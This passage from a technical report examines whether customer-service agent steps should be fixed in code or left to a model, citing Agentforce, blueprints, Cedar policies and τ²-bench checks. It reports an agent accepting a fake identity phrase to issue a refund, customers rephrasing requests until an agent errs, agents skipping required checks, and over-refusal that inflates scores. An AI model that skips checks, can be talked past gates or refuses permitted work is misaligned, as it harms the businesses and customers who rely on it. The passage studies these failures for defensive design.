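| One correct outcome on agreed facts | Experienced staff reach the same answer | Staff disagree, or the policy says "reasonable" or "may" |
| Structured inputs | Dates, amounts and codes from a database | Letters, photographs and explanations |
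| Volume | The question comes up thousands of times | The question is rare |
| Cost and reversibility of error | Errors are costly and code makes fewer of them | Errors are costly and code makes more of them |
| Duty to give reasons | The organisation must state the exact ground | The reasons depend on weighing one person's circumstances |
| Stability of the rule | It rarely changes, or only its numbers do | Its structure changes often |

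An organisation should first check whether the step has one correct outcome in each case, because otherwise there is no correct answer to write into code. It can test this with little effort by giving two experienced employees the same 50 past cases, with the facts already settled, and asking each to decide them alone. If they disagree on ten, the policy doesn't yet contain a rule for the step. The organisation can then either write one or accept that the step needs judgement.

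A model can now read unstructured input, such as an ordinary email, and produce the date and reason code that the next step needs. Bovens and Zouridis observed that automating one step forces an organisation to standardise the steps before it, which is why the Dutch students had to fill in forms. With a model, customers no longer have to fit their problem into a form, but the organisation takes on the risk that the model misreads what they write.

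A high-stakes step should use whichever method makes fewer mistakes, a fixed rule or the model's judgement. For a vague term, that may well be judgement. Whether a mistake can be undone is a separate matter, and Safin and Balta (2026) argue in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that it depends on the action itself, not on who authorises it. They distinguish writes that are easy to undo, such as a draft or pending record, from those that are hard to undo, such as a payment or final submission. A manager's approval makes a wrong payment less likely but no easier to recover. If a shop's agent instead creates a pending refund that the shop can cancel until the evening, the shop can tolerate more errors in the steps before it.

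Safin and Balta also distinguish checkpoints, which always stop the workflow at the same place to bring in a person, from escalation, where the agent decides when it needs a person's help. A checkpoint is safer before a large payment, because a model that has confidently misread the case is unlikely to escalate it. Escalation suits steps where most cases are easy and nobody can list the hard ones in advance.

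The need to give reasons is a less clear-cut criterion, because it can favour either a rule or judgement. A fixed procedure can identify exactly which condition a customer failed, which a US lender needs for a denial letter, but not why the limit is 30 days rather than 45. Defenders of standards, whose arguments Citron summarises, argue that a decision maker who has to weigh a case openly reveals considerations that a rule hides. To get some of both benefits, Citron suggests software that lists the factors a person should consider and requires them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. The same form works for a guided step in which a model weighs the factors, although the model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

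Rules also change, and agencies often take time to put new law into their software, which makes wrong decisions until it is updated. A model that reads the written policy can start using a new version the same day. This advantage is small when only a number changes, since replacing 30 with 45 in a decision table takes minutes. It matters more if the organisation keeps adding exceptions or reorganising the policy.

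Many steps that seem to need judgement include some easy cases that a fixed rule can decide. Suppose a benefits office accepts late claims from people with a "reasonable excuse". Code could accept the claim of anyone whose records show they were in hospital at the deadline, and send all other claims to an official with a summary from the model. The office would get most of the speed of automation without automatically refusing anyone whose excuse isn't on an approved list.

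Citron advised against automating discretion on the assumption that software could only apply rules, which was fair in 2008. A language model can at least read a plea of extenuating circumstances that no programmer foresaw. That weakens the practical objection, but it doesn't settle who has the authority to decide. If a statute says that an official may waive a debt, the official should still make the decision, however good the model's recommendation is.

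### When a fixed procedure pays for itself

Some of these criteria translate into a simple calculation. Suppose an organisation expects $n$ cases. The model gets a share $m$ of them wrong and a fixed procedure would get a share $r$ wrong. Each error costs $c$, the model costs $k$ per case to run, and the fixed procedure costs $B$ to build. Leaving the step to the model costs $n(mc + k)$. Using the fixed procedure costs $B + nrc$, if running the code costs next to nothing. The fixed procedure is cheaper when

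$$n[(m - r)c + k] > B$$

In a hypothetical workflow of 20,000 cases, the model makes errors in 2% of cases and a fixed rule in 0.5%, and each error costs $60. The model costs $0.05 per case to run, and the fixed rule costs $15,000 to build. The rule saves $0.95 per case, of which $0.90 comes from fewer errors and $0.05 from not running the model. Over 20,000 cases it saves $19,000, which is $4,000 more than it cost to build. It would break even at about 15,800 cases.

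Now suppose the office makes the "reasonable excuse" decision using only a fixed list of accepted excuses. The list doesn't cover the claimant whose carer was in hospital, or many others, so its error rate is 6%. Each case costs $2.35 more than it would with the model. The office loses $47,000 on top of the $15,000 it spent on the code, and the loss would grow with more cases.

| Illustrative scenario | Saving per case from the fixed procedure | Saving over 20,000 cases | Result after the $15,000 build |
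|---|---|---|---|
| Clear rule: model 2% wrong, rule 0.5% | $0.95 | $19,000 | $4,000 gain |
| Vague term: model 2% wrong, rule 6% | −$2.35 | −$47,000 | $62,000 loss |
| Clear rule, better model: model 1% wrong, rule 0.5% | $0.35 | $7,000 | $8,000 loss |
| Clear rule, better model, errors cost $600 | $3.05 | $61,000 | $46,000 gain |

Only $1,000 of the $19,000 saving in the clear-rule example comes from no longer running the model. The rest comes from avoiding errors, so the result depends heavily on two error rates that few organisations have measured. If the rule's error rate were 0.9% instead of 0.5%, the procedure would no longer pay for itself. The same would be true if the shop had to rewrite the code twice at $2,500 each time, assuming that changing the model's instructions cost nothing.

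The meaning of an error rate is uncertain when the term being applied is vague. Calculating the 2% and 6% requires a right answer for each case, perhaps from a panel of experienced officials who decided a sample. If the panel members disagree with each other in 10% of cases, the office can conclude very little from a gap of four percentage points.

The build cost $B$ should include testing. Citron wants independent policy experts to write test cases, and agencies to run them before launch, during rollout and whenever the policy changes. Skipping the tests can make $B$ look small, but the rule may have a much higher error rate than the organisation assumed.

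The formula also treats every error alike. A programming mistake affects every matching case until someone fixes it, as in Colorado, but once the organisation finds the mistake, it can search its database for the people affected and put things right. A model's irregular errors are harder to trace, and the customers affected may never learn that someone else in the same position got a different answer.

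### How errors build up across steps

The formula deals with one step at a time, but a customer needs all of them to go right. In the kettle refund example, eight model-judged steps at 99% each left about 92% of cases free of errors. If the model handles only reading, classifying and replying, and the other five steps run as code without errors, that share rises to 0.99³, or about 97%. Over 20,000 cases, the number with an error would fall from about 1,550 to about 600.

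This multiplication assumes that errors are independent, so an error in one step doesn't change the chance of an error in another. That is close to the worst case, since about 92% of eight-step cases would still be clean if no two errors ever fell in the same case. If the same confusing 1% of messages caused every error, 99% of cases would be clean, and moving five steps into code would gain nothing. Real errors probably overlap partly, because a badly written complaint can cause errors at several steps. The calculation also assumes that the model never corrects its own mistakes.

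The 97% share of clean cases is also optimistic because it assumes the code makes no errors. If each of the five fixed steps is wrong in 0.5% of cases, the share falls to about 95%.

A fixed rule can also make the wrong decision if it receives the wrong facts. Suppose a model reads the purchase date from a photographed receipt and gets it wrong in 2% of cases. If one misreading in four moves the date to the other side of the 30-day limit, the shop makes the wrong decision in 0.5% of cases, even though its code is flawless. If the model instead has to identify the reason for the return, such as "defective" or "changed mind", nearly every mistake could change the refund. The error rate would then stay close to 2%, and the shop would have spent $15,000 on code without making its decisions much more accurate. It would also still have to pay for a model to read the message.

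The best remedy is often to get the fact from a better source. The shop can take the date from its own order database and ask the customer to confirm the reason before any code uses it. If the model has to extract a fact, the shop should store the value with the sentence or image it came from, so someone can check it later.

### Whether better models will make fixed steps unnecessary

In the illustrative figures, halving the model's error rate turned the procedure's $4,000 gain into an $8,000 loss. If models keep improving, many procedures that pay today could soon stop paying. Some researchers think the structure around a model is temporary support that builders can now remove, while others think a model should never control a known procedure, however capable it is.

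Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, argue for removing external orchestration from procedural tasks. They tested the same model on three set procedures using two methods. In the first, they put the entire procedure in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and let the model track its own progress. In the second, LangGraph, a framework for building agents, tracked the conversation and gave the model routing instructions at every turn. They ran 200 conversations for each combination of procedure and method and had a language model grade them.

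| Task | Points in the procedure | Failures when the model steered | Failures when LangGraph steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 14 | 11.5% | 24% |
| Zoom technical support | 14 | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 55 | 5% | 17% |

The model did better alone on every task, including the longest, which suggests that more structure isn't always safer. One plausible reason is that customers don't follow a fixed order. They may give their travel dates before the agent asks, or change their mind about the destination, and a model given the whole procedure can adapt more easily than one given instructions a turn at a time.

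The experiment tested who should steer a conversation, so a shop could accept the result in full and still have code compute the refund and block any payment over the limit. Good grades are also weak evidence that an agent followed the rules, because an agent can skip an eligibility check and still give the same reply, as Mohammadi's simulated refund desk showed. A 5% failure rate on insurance claims would mean 1,000 failures in 20,000 cases. That may be better than the alternative tested, but few insurers would want to explain it to a regulator.

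Qi and colleagues take the opposite view, calling it a "category error" to let a model that samples its decisions control a known procedure, however strong the model is. They also reject the usual fixes. When an agent reviews its own work and tries again, the model must decide whether to retry and when to stop, and it can get those decisions wrong too. Requiring a fixed format guarantees a well-formed answer, but the answer can still skip a step.

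As evidence, they report results on OSWorld, a set of tasks that an agent carries out on a real computer. Their agent, which ran its loop in code and called Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the judgements, succeeded on 86.8% of tasks in the three areas they targeted, with at most 15 steps per task. Working alone with up to 100 steps, the same model scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard. Their design also changed what information the model saw at each step, so running the loop in code may not explain all of this large gain.

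Organisations have always relied on clerks to follow procedures, and clerks also forget steps. "Category error" is therefore too strong if it means that organisations should never rely on something fallible for this work. The error rate is what matters for most purposes. A model that got each step right 99.99% of the time would make a mistake in about 16 of 20,000 cases, if each case had eight independent steps. Colorado's software did far worse even though it followed its instructions exactly, because the instructions were wrong.

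Qi and colleagues have a better argument where the organisation needs a guarantee. A low average error rate offers little protection against customers who profit from errors. Someone who wants an undeserved refund can rephrase the request fifty times and share the wording that works, so a failure that happens once in 10,000 ordinary conversations may soon happen every day. A payment limit in code applies equally to all fifty versions. Identity checks, payment limits and the exact text of legal notices should therefore stay fixed even if models become much more reliable. The order of an agent's questions is a good candidate to hand back to the model.

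Better models also make fixed procedures cheaper to build. Qi and colleagues propose a design in which a model can write a new function. The program adopts the function only if it passes a set of tests, and then runs it as ordinary code. In the illustrative example with the better model, the fixed procedure saved $7,000 and cost $15,000. If a model wrote most of the code and the cost fell to $3,000, the procedure would pay for itself again, as long as someone who knows the policy had written the tests.

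## How agent platforms let builders fix some steps

A shop that makes its return window a fixed rule needs software to enforce it, because a model instructed to "always check the return window" may still skip the check. Agent platforms offer stronger methods, which differ in where the fixed part sits. It can surround a conversation that the model mostly runs, be a program that calls the model only for particular tasks, or sit between the agent and its tools.

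The best-documented example of the first approach is Agentforce, which Salesforce, a maker of customer-records software, sells for building service and sales agents.

### Six levels of control in Agentforce

An Agentforce agent has subagents that each handle one job, such as returns or troubleshooting, using tools called actions. Kharrat and van Leuken, two product managers at Salesforce, describe six levels of control that builders can add.

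| Level | What the builder adds | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Free action selection | Descriptions of the subagents and actions | Which to use, what to ask, when to stop and what to reply |
| 2. Instructions | Rules and guidance in ordinary language | The same things, and how to apply each instruction |
| 3. Grounding in data | Policy articles and records that software retrieves for the model | The same things, and what the policy means for this case |
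| 4. Variables | Stored values, with conditions that expose or hide actions | Which of the exposed actions to use |
| 5. Coded actions | Fixed sequences of operations | Whether to run one, often with what inputs, and how to interpret the result |
| 6. Agent Script | Code that controls the order of steps | Whatever the script leaves open, usually the conversation and the choice among permitted actions |

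At level 2, the builder can type instructions into separate boxes, but the model receives them together in no set order. If one box tells it to check interviewers' calendars and another begins "Then propose", it may be unclear what "then" refers to. The builder has little control at this level and has to rely on wording. Kharrat and van Leuken suggest using five to ten instructions and marking the important ones with words such as "mandatory".

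Level 4 is the first level at which builders can enforce anything. In one example, a troubleshooting agent has one action that fetches the repair steps and another that guides the customer through them. The second action stays hidden from the model until a variable holds the fetched steps, so the model can't start guiding the customer before it has fetched them.

Despite their numbering, the top three levels guarantee different things rather than steadily more control, and a refund agent needs all three. A coded action will compute the kettle refund as $70 every time it runs, but the model may not run it. A condition on a variable can block payment until the identity check has passed, but it can't make the check run. Agent Script can force the check to run.

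Kharrat and van Leuken also warn against scripting everything. Some shoppers care first about price and others about size, so a script with one fixed order will annoy some of them. One giant script would be hard to maintain for an IT helpdesk with 500 kinds of request, so Kharrat and van Leuken advise coding the important procedures, such as password resets, separately and letting the model choose among them. If a process needs no interpretation, they recommend ordinary software with no language model.

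### One turn through the reasoning engine

Suppose the kettle customer writes, "It trips the fuse every time and I'd like my money back." In an agent that uses Agent Script, Agentforce handles the message roughly like this:

1. A model compares the message with the name and description of each subagent and picks one.
2. Code in a block called `before_reasoning` runs. It might fetch the customer's order, and the model has no say in whether it does.
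3. The engine works through the if/else conditions in the script and builds a prompt from the text whose conditions hold. On day 24, the model receives the instructions for an order inside the return window and never sees the others.
4. The model receives this prompt, the conversation and the list of available actions. It can run an action, ask the customer something or reply.
5. If it runs an action, the engine returns the result and goes back to step 2.
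6. When the model has finished, code in a block called `after_reasoning` can force a move to another subagent.
7. A further check tests whether the reply rests on the retrieved data before the customer gets it. This check uses a language model too.

The routing in step 1 doesn't need a large model. Mui writes in *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable* that Salesforce routes with specialised models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and that many routing decisions take about 50 milliseconds.

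Because the engine returns to step 2 after every action, `before_reasoning` can run several times while the customer waits for one reply, so a payment placed there could go out twice. In its guidance for software architects, Salesforce tells builders to keep such actions out of the block unless repeating them is acceptable.

The `after_reasoning` block may not run. If a builder marks an action's output as displayable and the model chooses to show it, the engine leaves the loop immediately and skips the block. Salesforce recommends moving any essential logic to the start of the next subagent.

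Salesforce's technical pages also differ on when the `after_reasoning` block runs. *Agent Script Reference* places it after the model's loop has ended, while a worked example in *Agent Script Flow of Control* processes it just before sending the prompt to the model. A bank that depends on this block for a compliance check should test when it runs.

### A refund script

Early in 2025, an engineer testing a Salesforce refund agent typed "my very valid and very verified email" when prompted for proof of identity. Mui reports that the agent accepted this and prepared to issue the refund. The model had treated the phrase as a plausible answer, and no code checked whether it was true.

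The following simplified script, in the style of Agent Script, would have stopped that refund. Lines that begin with a vertical bar are text for the model, and the rest runs as code.

```
subagent Refund:
  reasoning:
    instructions: ->
      if @variables.identity_verified == False:
        transition to @subagent.Identity

      run @actions.get_order
        with order_id = @variables.order_id
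        set @variables.days = @outputs.days_since_purchase
        set @variables.price_paid = @outputs.price_paid
        set @variables.refunded = @outputs.already_refunded

      set @variables.refund_allowed = False
      if @variables.days <= 30 and @variables.refunded == False:
        set @variables.refund_allowed = True
        | Offer a refund of {!@variables.price_paid} and
          ask the customer to confirm.
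      else:
        | Explain that a colleague must look at this case.

    actions:
      pay_refund: @actions.pay_refund
        with order_id = @variables.order_id
        with amount = @variables.price_paid
        available when @variables.refund_allowed == True
```

The first condition is the identity gate. In Salesforce's *Agentforce Example*, a customer-support agent verifies a customer's identity by emailing them a code and checking the code they type back. The script above works only if the result of that check sets `identity_verified`. If the model could set the variable itself, the engineer's sentence might work again, so Salesforce tells builders never to let the model control a gate.

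The last line withholds the payment tool from the model until the order has passed the window check, so a customer can't persuade the model to call it before then. The amount comes from the order record, so the model can't mistakenly refund the $80 list price.

After a payment, the engine runs the instructions again, finds that the order is already refunded and closes the gate. This depends on the order system updating immediately. If the update takes a minute, the gate stays open and the model could issue a second refund, so the payment system should also reject repeat refunds for the same order.

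Several things remain probabilistic:

- The router may never send the message to this script. A complaint about a tripping fuse looks a lot like a troubleshooting request, and a customer who lands in the troubleshooting subagent won't reach the refund rules.
- Moves between subagents are one-way, so after the identity check the customer's next message goes through the router again.
- The model may have to work out the order number from the conversation. If the customer bought two kettles, the code could apply every rule correctly to the wrong one.
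- The model decides whether the customer has confirmed, and whether to call the payment tool once it becomes available.
- The model writes the reply, and could still promise free return postage that the shop doesn't offer.

The last of these matters for legally required disclosures. Kharrat and van Leuken give an example in which a disclaimer follows a vertical bar, and state that the model has to output it word for word. But according to the reference page on reasoning instructions, also part of Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, such text goes to the model as a natural-language instruction. The model will probably repeat a short disclaimer accurately, but this isn't guaranteed. An organisation that must give exact wording would do better to have the script run an action that emails the approved text.

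Builders can describe a procedure in ordinary English and Agentforce will turn it into code, which someone who knows the policy should then read. Kharrat and van Leuken's sample description tells the agent to refuse any return after 30 days and end the conversation. A UK shop that used it would be breaking the law on faulty goods, even if Agentforce translated the description accurately.

### Why Salesforce moved towards fixed steps

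Salesforce announced Agent Script on 13 October 2025. In *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, Winkelmeyer (2025) named order refunds and loan applications as tasks that must follow strict steps. A week later, in *Agentforce's Agent Graph*, Mui described customers whose agents lost track of their goal. For example, an agent helping someone fill in a home builder's inquiry form might never return to the form after being asked about the weather in Austin.

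In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives' trust in language models had declined. According to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*, Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, said everyone had been more confident in the models a year earlier.

Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Agentforce's chief technology officer, said that models began to omit instructions when given more than eight, according to *"Illusions" affect "reliability"!* (2025), Wallstreetcn's summary of the report. Eight is within the range of five to ten that Kharrat and van Leuken recommend.

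Vivint, a home security company, used Agentforce to support 2.5 million customers and had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction. The agent sometimes didn't send one, for reasons not given in the account. Vivint and Salesforce fixed this with "deterministic triggers", which send the survey without relying on the model. A missing survey does little harm, but a lender whose agent sometimes failed to send denial notices would be breaking the law, and the affected customers might not know they should have received one.

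Salesforce replied that the report had misdescribed its strategy. Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, said the company wanted more control over how agents operate and had not lost trust in the models. A spokesperson told IT Brief New Zealand that the company's confidence in the models "has increased, not declined". Salesforce's *In 2025, AI Grew Up — and Learned to Play by the Rules* (2025) presents deterministic logic as a step forward for AI.

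The dispute is mostly about motive: whether Salesforce's executives trust the models less or simply want more control. Thattai himself said that a model's reasoning can become less consistent as a process gets more complex, and that 90% consistency is unacceptable in finance or healthcare. Keenan, an analyst, mocks the idea of a retreat in *What the "Salesforce Capitulated on LLMs" crowd reveals about the chatbot fallacy*, but accepts that the surveys went missing and that models dropped steps. Salesforce had also announced the fix two months before the report. Builders got the same product whatever the motive, and it became generally available in February 2026.

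Salesforce says agents follow written instructions 95% of the time and calls the remaining 5% a dealbreaker for order returns. Kharrat and van Leuken promise a "mathematical guarantee" that authentication will run before a money transfer. Both are the vendor's own claims about its product. The guarantee is believable for the order of steps, since ordinary code can enforce that, but it doesn't cover the model's choices around those steps. No independent test seems to have compared Agentforce agents with and without the product, so Agent Script's effect on wrong refunds is unknown.

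Other vendors fix much the same steps. Kore.ai's guide to its agent language, *ABL Programming and Scripting Constructs*, recommends scripted flows for payments, identity verification and regulated disclosures.

### Code that holds the whole workflow

Agent Script still lets a model choose among tools inside each subagent. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes that choice. In its design, built at the Chinese technology company Alibaba, an expert's procedure becomes a program called a blueprint. The program determines every step and calls the model only for bounded tasks, such as summarising an error log. It can also require the model's answer in a set format and reject one that doesn't fit.

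With a blueprint, the kettle refund would run like the earlier version with coded rules. The model would only read, classify and draft, and it would have no access to a payment tool.

Qiu and colleagues tested the design on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans trips under many constraints, including explicit requests such as a budget and common-sense rules such as not visiting the same restaurant twice. They compared the design with ReAct, a standard reason-and-act loop, and ATLAS, a Google system in which several specialised agents work together. All three used Claude Sonnet 4.

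| Share of plans that met | ReAct | ATLAS | Blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every common-sense rule | 16.50% | 31.00% | 54.44% |
| Every explicit request | 39.10% | 42.00% | 38.89% |
| Everything | 10.40% | 18.00% | 35.56% |

The blueprint did much better on the common-sense rules, many of which its code enforced. For example, the program removed restaurants already used from the options, so the model couldn't pick one twice. The blueprint had less structure around the explicit requests and did slightly worse than ATLAS on them. Fixing some rules in code did little for the rest, and nearly two-thirds of the plans still failed at least one requirement.

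To test whether the blueprint won because it had been given more knowledge of the rules, the researchers added all the same rules to the other agents' prompts. On 100 tasks, the blueprint scored 37.20 and the best of the others, ATLAS, scored 24.50. This supports the researchers' view that enforcing a rule works better than stating it.

However, the paper's figures don't fit together well. Qiu and colleagues report only 11 violations of common-sense rules across 1,000 plans, but if 54% of those plans met every rule, about 456 broke at least one. The score in the 100-task test is meant to average the shares of common-sense rules and explicit requests that each plan met. The blueprint's main results would then give a score of about 71, not the reported 37.

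The blueprint and ATLAS may have been tested on different tasks. Each of the blueprint's percentages in the table matches a whole number of plans out of 180, the size of the benchmark's smaller validation set, and none matches a whole number out of 1,000. The ATLAS percentages match whole numbers out of 1,000 but not out of 180. Coded rules probably do have an advantage, because a program that removes used restaurants can't choose them again, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

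The gap also depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, 40% of plans passed with the blueprint and 35% with ATLAS, a much smaller difference than with Claude Sonnet 4. These models are well behind the best of late 2026, so the results don't show how much a blueprint would help a current model.

Alibaba's own use of the design is closer to a refund desk. One blueprint diagnoses servers that run out of memory. One step takes a snapshot of the server's memory, which briefly freezes the server, so it shouldn't be done while customers are using that machine. The program blocks the snapshot until the server is out of service. Before Alibaba added this check, about six incidents a quarter involved a snapshot of a live server, and afterwards there were none. This is a before-and-after comparison from the company itself, but the check is simple and should prevent this kind of error.

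A second blueprint, which investigates crashes in an Android app, cut false reports from about 30% to 8%. It stops and refers the case to a person when it can't match a crash to the source code. Another check requires evidence of the code change that caused the crash. When the researchers removed this check, the system identified a nonexistent file as the cause. A refund workflow could similarly stop when it finds no matching order, instead of letting the model guess one.

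Blueprints don't need much code. One for employees' leave requests has 87 lines, and the memory and crash blueprints have around 300 each. Of 53 workflows that staff wrote with an AI assistant's help, more than 90% passed a basic test within five rounds of discussion. Some of the rest failed because the business rules contradicted each other, so someone had to settle the policy before anyone could program it.

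### A policy engine between the agent and its tools

Builders can also let the agent plan its own work while using a policy engine to check each tool call. A policy engine is a separate program that compares the proposed call with a set of rules and permits or refuses it. Researchers have built related checks, including ToolGuard and PolicyGuide, and cloud companies now sell checks of this kind.

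Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, has one called Policy, which Amazon announced in December 2025. The agent reaches its tools through a gateway, and the engine checks each call there against rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. A simplified rule for refunds of up to $100 looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refunds___pay_refund",
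  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount_in_cents <= 10000
};
```

Cedar blocks any call that no rule permits, so the shop doesn't need a second rule to forbid a $150 refund. The shop could add a rule that permits larger refunds for a different user, such as a manager. If one rule permits a call and another forbids it, Cedar blocks the call.

A shop can change the agent's prompt, script and model without changing the refund limit, because the rule doesn't depend on any of them. Different people can also maintain the limit and build the agent. Keeping the rule separate helps a compliance team, which can read and approve an eight-line rule much more easily than a whole workflow. However, the rule applies only to calls that pass through the gateway, so the engine can't check a refund if a developer connects the agent directly to the payment system.

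A limit is also a much weaker control than a calculation. If the agent fails to apply the discount and proposes an $80 refund for the kettle, the engine will permit it because it is under the $100 limit. The engine also cannot make the agent pay a refund the shop owes.

To add the return window to the rule, the payment tool should accept only an order number and look up the purchase date and price itself. If the model fills in `days_since_purchase` instead, a rule requiring 30 or less will only make the engine check a value the model supplied.

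Cedar also evaluates each request using only the information supplied with it and doesn't store earlier ones. Five refunds of $90 on the same order would each satisfy the $100 limit, so the shop's payment system needs to track the running total.

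## Experiments on customer-service agents that must follow a written policy

A policy engine can block a $150 refund that breaks policy, but this doesn't show the agent how to finish the case properly. Several research groups have measured how such checks affect an agent's work, mostly with τ²-bench, a test in which one language model plays the customer and the agent has to follow a company's written policy. Hard-coded checks made one agent better at refusing forbidden changes but much worse at completing permitted ones. A system that guided the agent through the procedure improved both, with the largest gains where the policy requires steps in a set order.

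### How τ²-bench works

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is a test built largely at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. It has 50 airline tasks and a little over 110 each for retail and telecom. For each area, the agent gets a written policy, a database of invented customers and 12 or 13 tools, about half of which can change the database.

The write tools don't enforce the policy, so if the agent tries to cancel a ticket against the policy, the cancellation goes through. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) points out that the airline policy warns the agent twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

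A second language model plays the customer, following a short scenario. In the telecom tasks, this customer also has a simulated phone with 30 functions, such as switching airplane mode on and off. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to talk the customer through each step.

When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. In one airline task, the customer wants to cancel a basic economy ticket they bought more than 24 hours ago without insurance. The policy forbids this, so the database should not change. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, runs the airline tasks continuously. Its *τ²-Bench* page shows GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, cancelling this ticket in one run and refusing in another.

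Some tasks also require the agent to tell the customer a particular figure. In another run, the same model correctly downgraded five bookings but failed the task because it told the customer they had saved $14,965 when the correct figure was $23,553. For the telecom tasks, the program instead tests outcomes such as whether the customer's mobile data works again.

This scoring is objective and inexpensive, but an agent that refuses every request will pass most tasks in which refusal is correct. An overall score can therefore hide the fact that an agent is useless, so success rates for correct refusals and permitted changes should be reported separately.

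The test also contains mistakes. Barres and colleagues found an error rate of 40% for the simulated retail customer, including 12% critical errors. The rate for the telecom customer was lower, at 16%, including 6% critical errors, because the simulated phone limits what that customer can do. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* leaderboard lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the first version's 50 airline tasks. Sierra corrected tasks in all three areas in a later release, *τ³-Bench*, after outside audits.

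### Success in every attempt

An organisation needs its agent to handle the same kind of request correctly every time. Researchers measure this with pass^k, the estimated probability that an agent succeeds at a task in all of $k$ attempts. If the agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and succeeds in $c$ of them, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over all tasks. The bottom of the fraction counts the ways to pick $k$ attempts from the $n$, and the top counts the picks that contain only successes.

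Suppose two agents each try three tasks four times. Both succeed in nine of their twelve attempts.

| | Successes on the three tasks | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 3 and 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Agent B | 4, 4 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Agent A succeeded in three of its four attempts at one task. Three of the six possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the task's pass^2 is 0.5. Its pass^4 is zero because one attempt failed.

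Agent B is easier to manage because it handles two tasks reliably and nearly always fails the third, which a shop could send to an employee. This consistency raises pass^4, so the score can go up even when the agent succeeds less often overall.

### The newest scores

The best current models have nearly solved the telecom tasks but not the airline ones. The newest scores are for single attempts, so they correspond to pass^1:

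| Tasks | Best score in late 2026 | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash, with GLM-5.2 level |
| Airline | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 |
| Banking (a newer, harder test) | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |

The telecom figure comes from the *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* run by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, and the airline figure comes from OpenRouter. The airline leader is an older model, and the scores just below it are less than a percentage point apart, so its first place means little. For retail, Sierra says only that leading models routinely score above 80%.

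Sierra built the banking test because existing tests rarely checked whether an agent could both find information and act on it. The agent has to find the relevant policy in a collection of 698 documents, and the average task draws on almost 19 of them. Three models score 50% to 51% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. In Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of single attempts, but its pass^4, the rate at which it succeeds in all four attempts at a task, was only 20.6%. Searching is only part of the difficulty. When Sierra launched the test in March 2026, the best result was about 40% even when models were given exactly the documents they needed.

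### Hard-coded checks on airline changes

ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns a written policy into Python code that checks each write call before it runs. If a call breaks a rule, the code blocks it and the agent gets an error message.

*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports how ToolGuard affected an agent running on GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026. The agent tried each of the 50 airline tasks four times. In 24 tasks it should refuse a forbidden change, and in the other 26 it should make a permitted change after following the required steps.

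| Airline tasks with GPT-5.4 | No checks | ToolGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing forbidden changes, single attempt | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Completing permitted changes, single attempt | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| All tasks, single attempt | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| All tasks, pass^4 | 0.46 | 0.52 |

ToolGuard prevented most of the wrongly granted changes, but it halved the agent's success with customers entitled to what they asked for. As in the comparison between agents A and B, the agent's pass^4 still rose because it failed the same tasks each time. An airline that looked only at pass^4 would conclude that the checks had helped.

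The checks did more harm to a better agent. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) ran the same comparison with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its pass^4 fell from 0.72 without checks to 0.58 with them. Without checks, the agent refused correctly in all four attempts on 23 of the 24 refusal tasks, so ToolGuard could fix only one more. With ToolGuard, the number of permitted changes it completed in all four attempts dropped from 13 to 5.

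This is probably because much of the policy concerns the conversation. For instance, the agent has to offer insurance and get an explicit yes before it books. About two-thirds of the airline policy's 43 requirements depend on what someone said or on an earlier lookup. According to *PolicyGuard*, ToolGuard's code receives only the proposed call and its values, but the later *PolicyGuide* paper lists it among systems that can use the conversation history, though only once the agent proposes a call.

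An experiment with PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own alternative, supports this explanation. Before each write call, a second language model reads the conversation and the policy, then either approves the call or tells the agent what is missing. When the researchers ran a basic version of this check without the conversation, the agent completed no permitted changes in 104 runs. With the conversation included, it completed 26% of them. The version without the conversation still scored 99% on refusals, slightly higher than the version with it.

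The full PolicyGuard adds a checklist for each write tool. It raised airline pass^4 from 0.46 to 0.58 with GPT-5.4, from 0.72 to 0.78 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 0.48 to 0.60 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With all three models, the agent refused correctly on every attempt at every refusal task and completed at least as many permitted changes as before.

Code is still suitable for some airline rules. For example, it can compare a booking time with a 24-hour limit without reading the conversation. *LEANGUARD* (2026) formalizes only the part of the policies that a tool check can enforce. The resulting 45 rules, which cover 43 tools, were corrected by hand. The paper also measures policy compliance separately from task completion, so that a gate doesn't look good just because it blocks everything.

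Measuring compliance also requires rules other than the gate's own. If the gate's rules misstate the policy, a count based on them will miss the resulting violations. *NOMOS* (2026) avoids this by counting violations with a separate set of handwritten rules.

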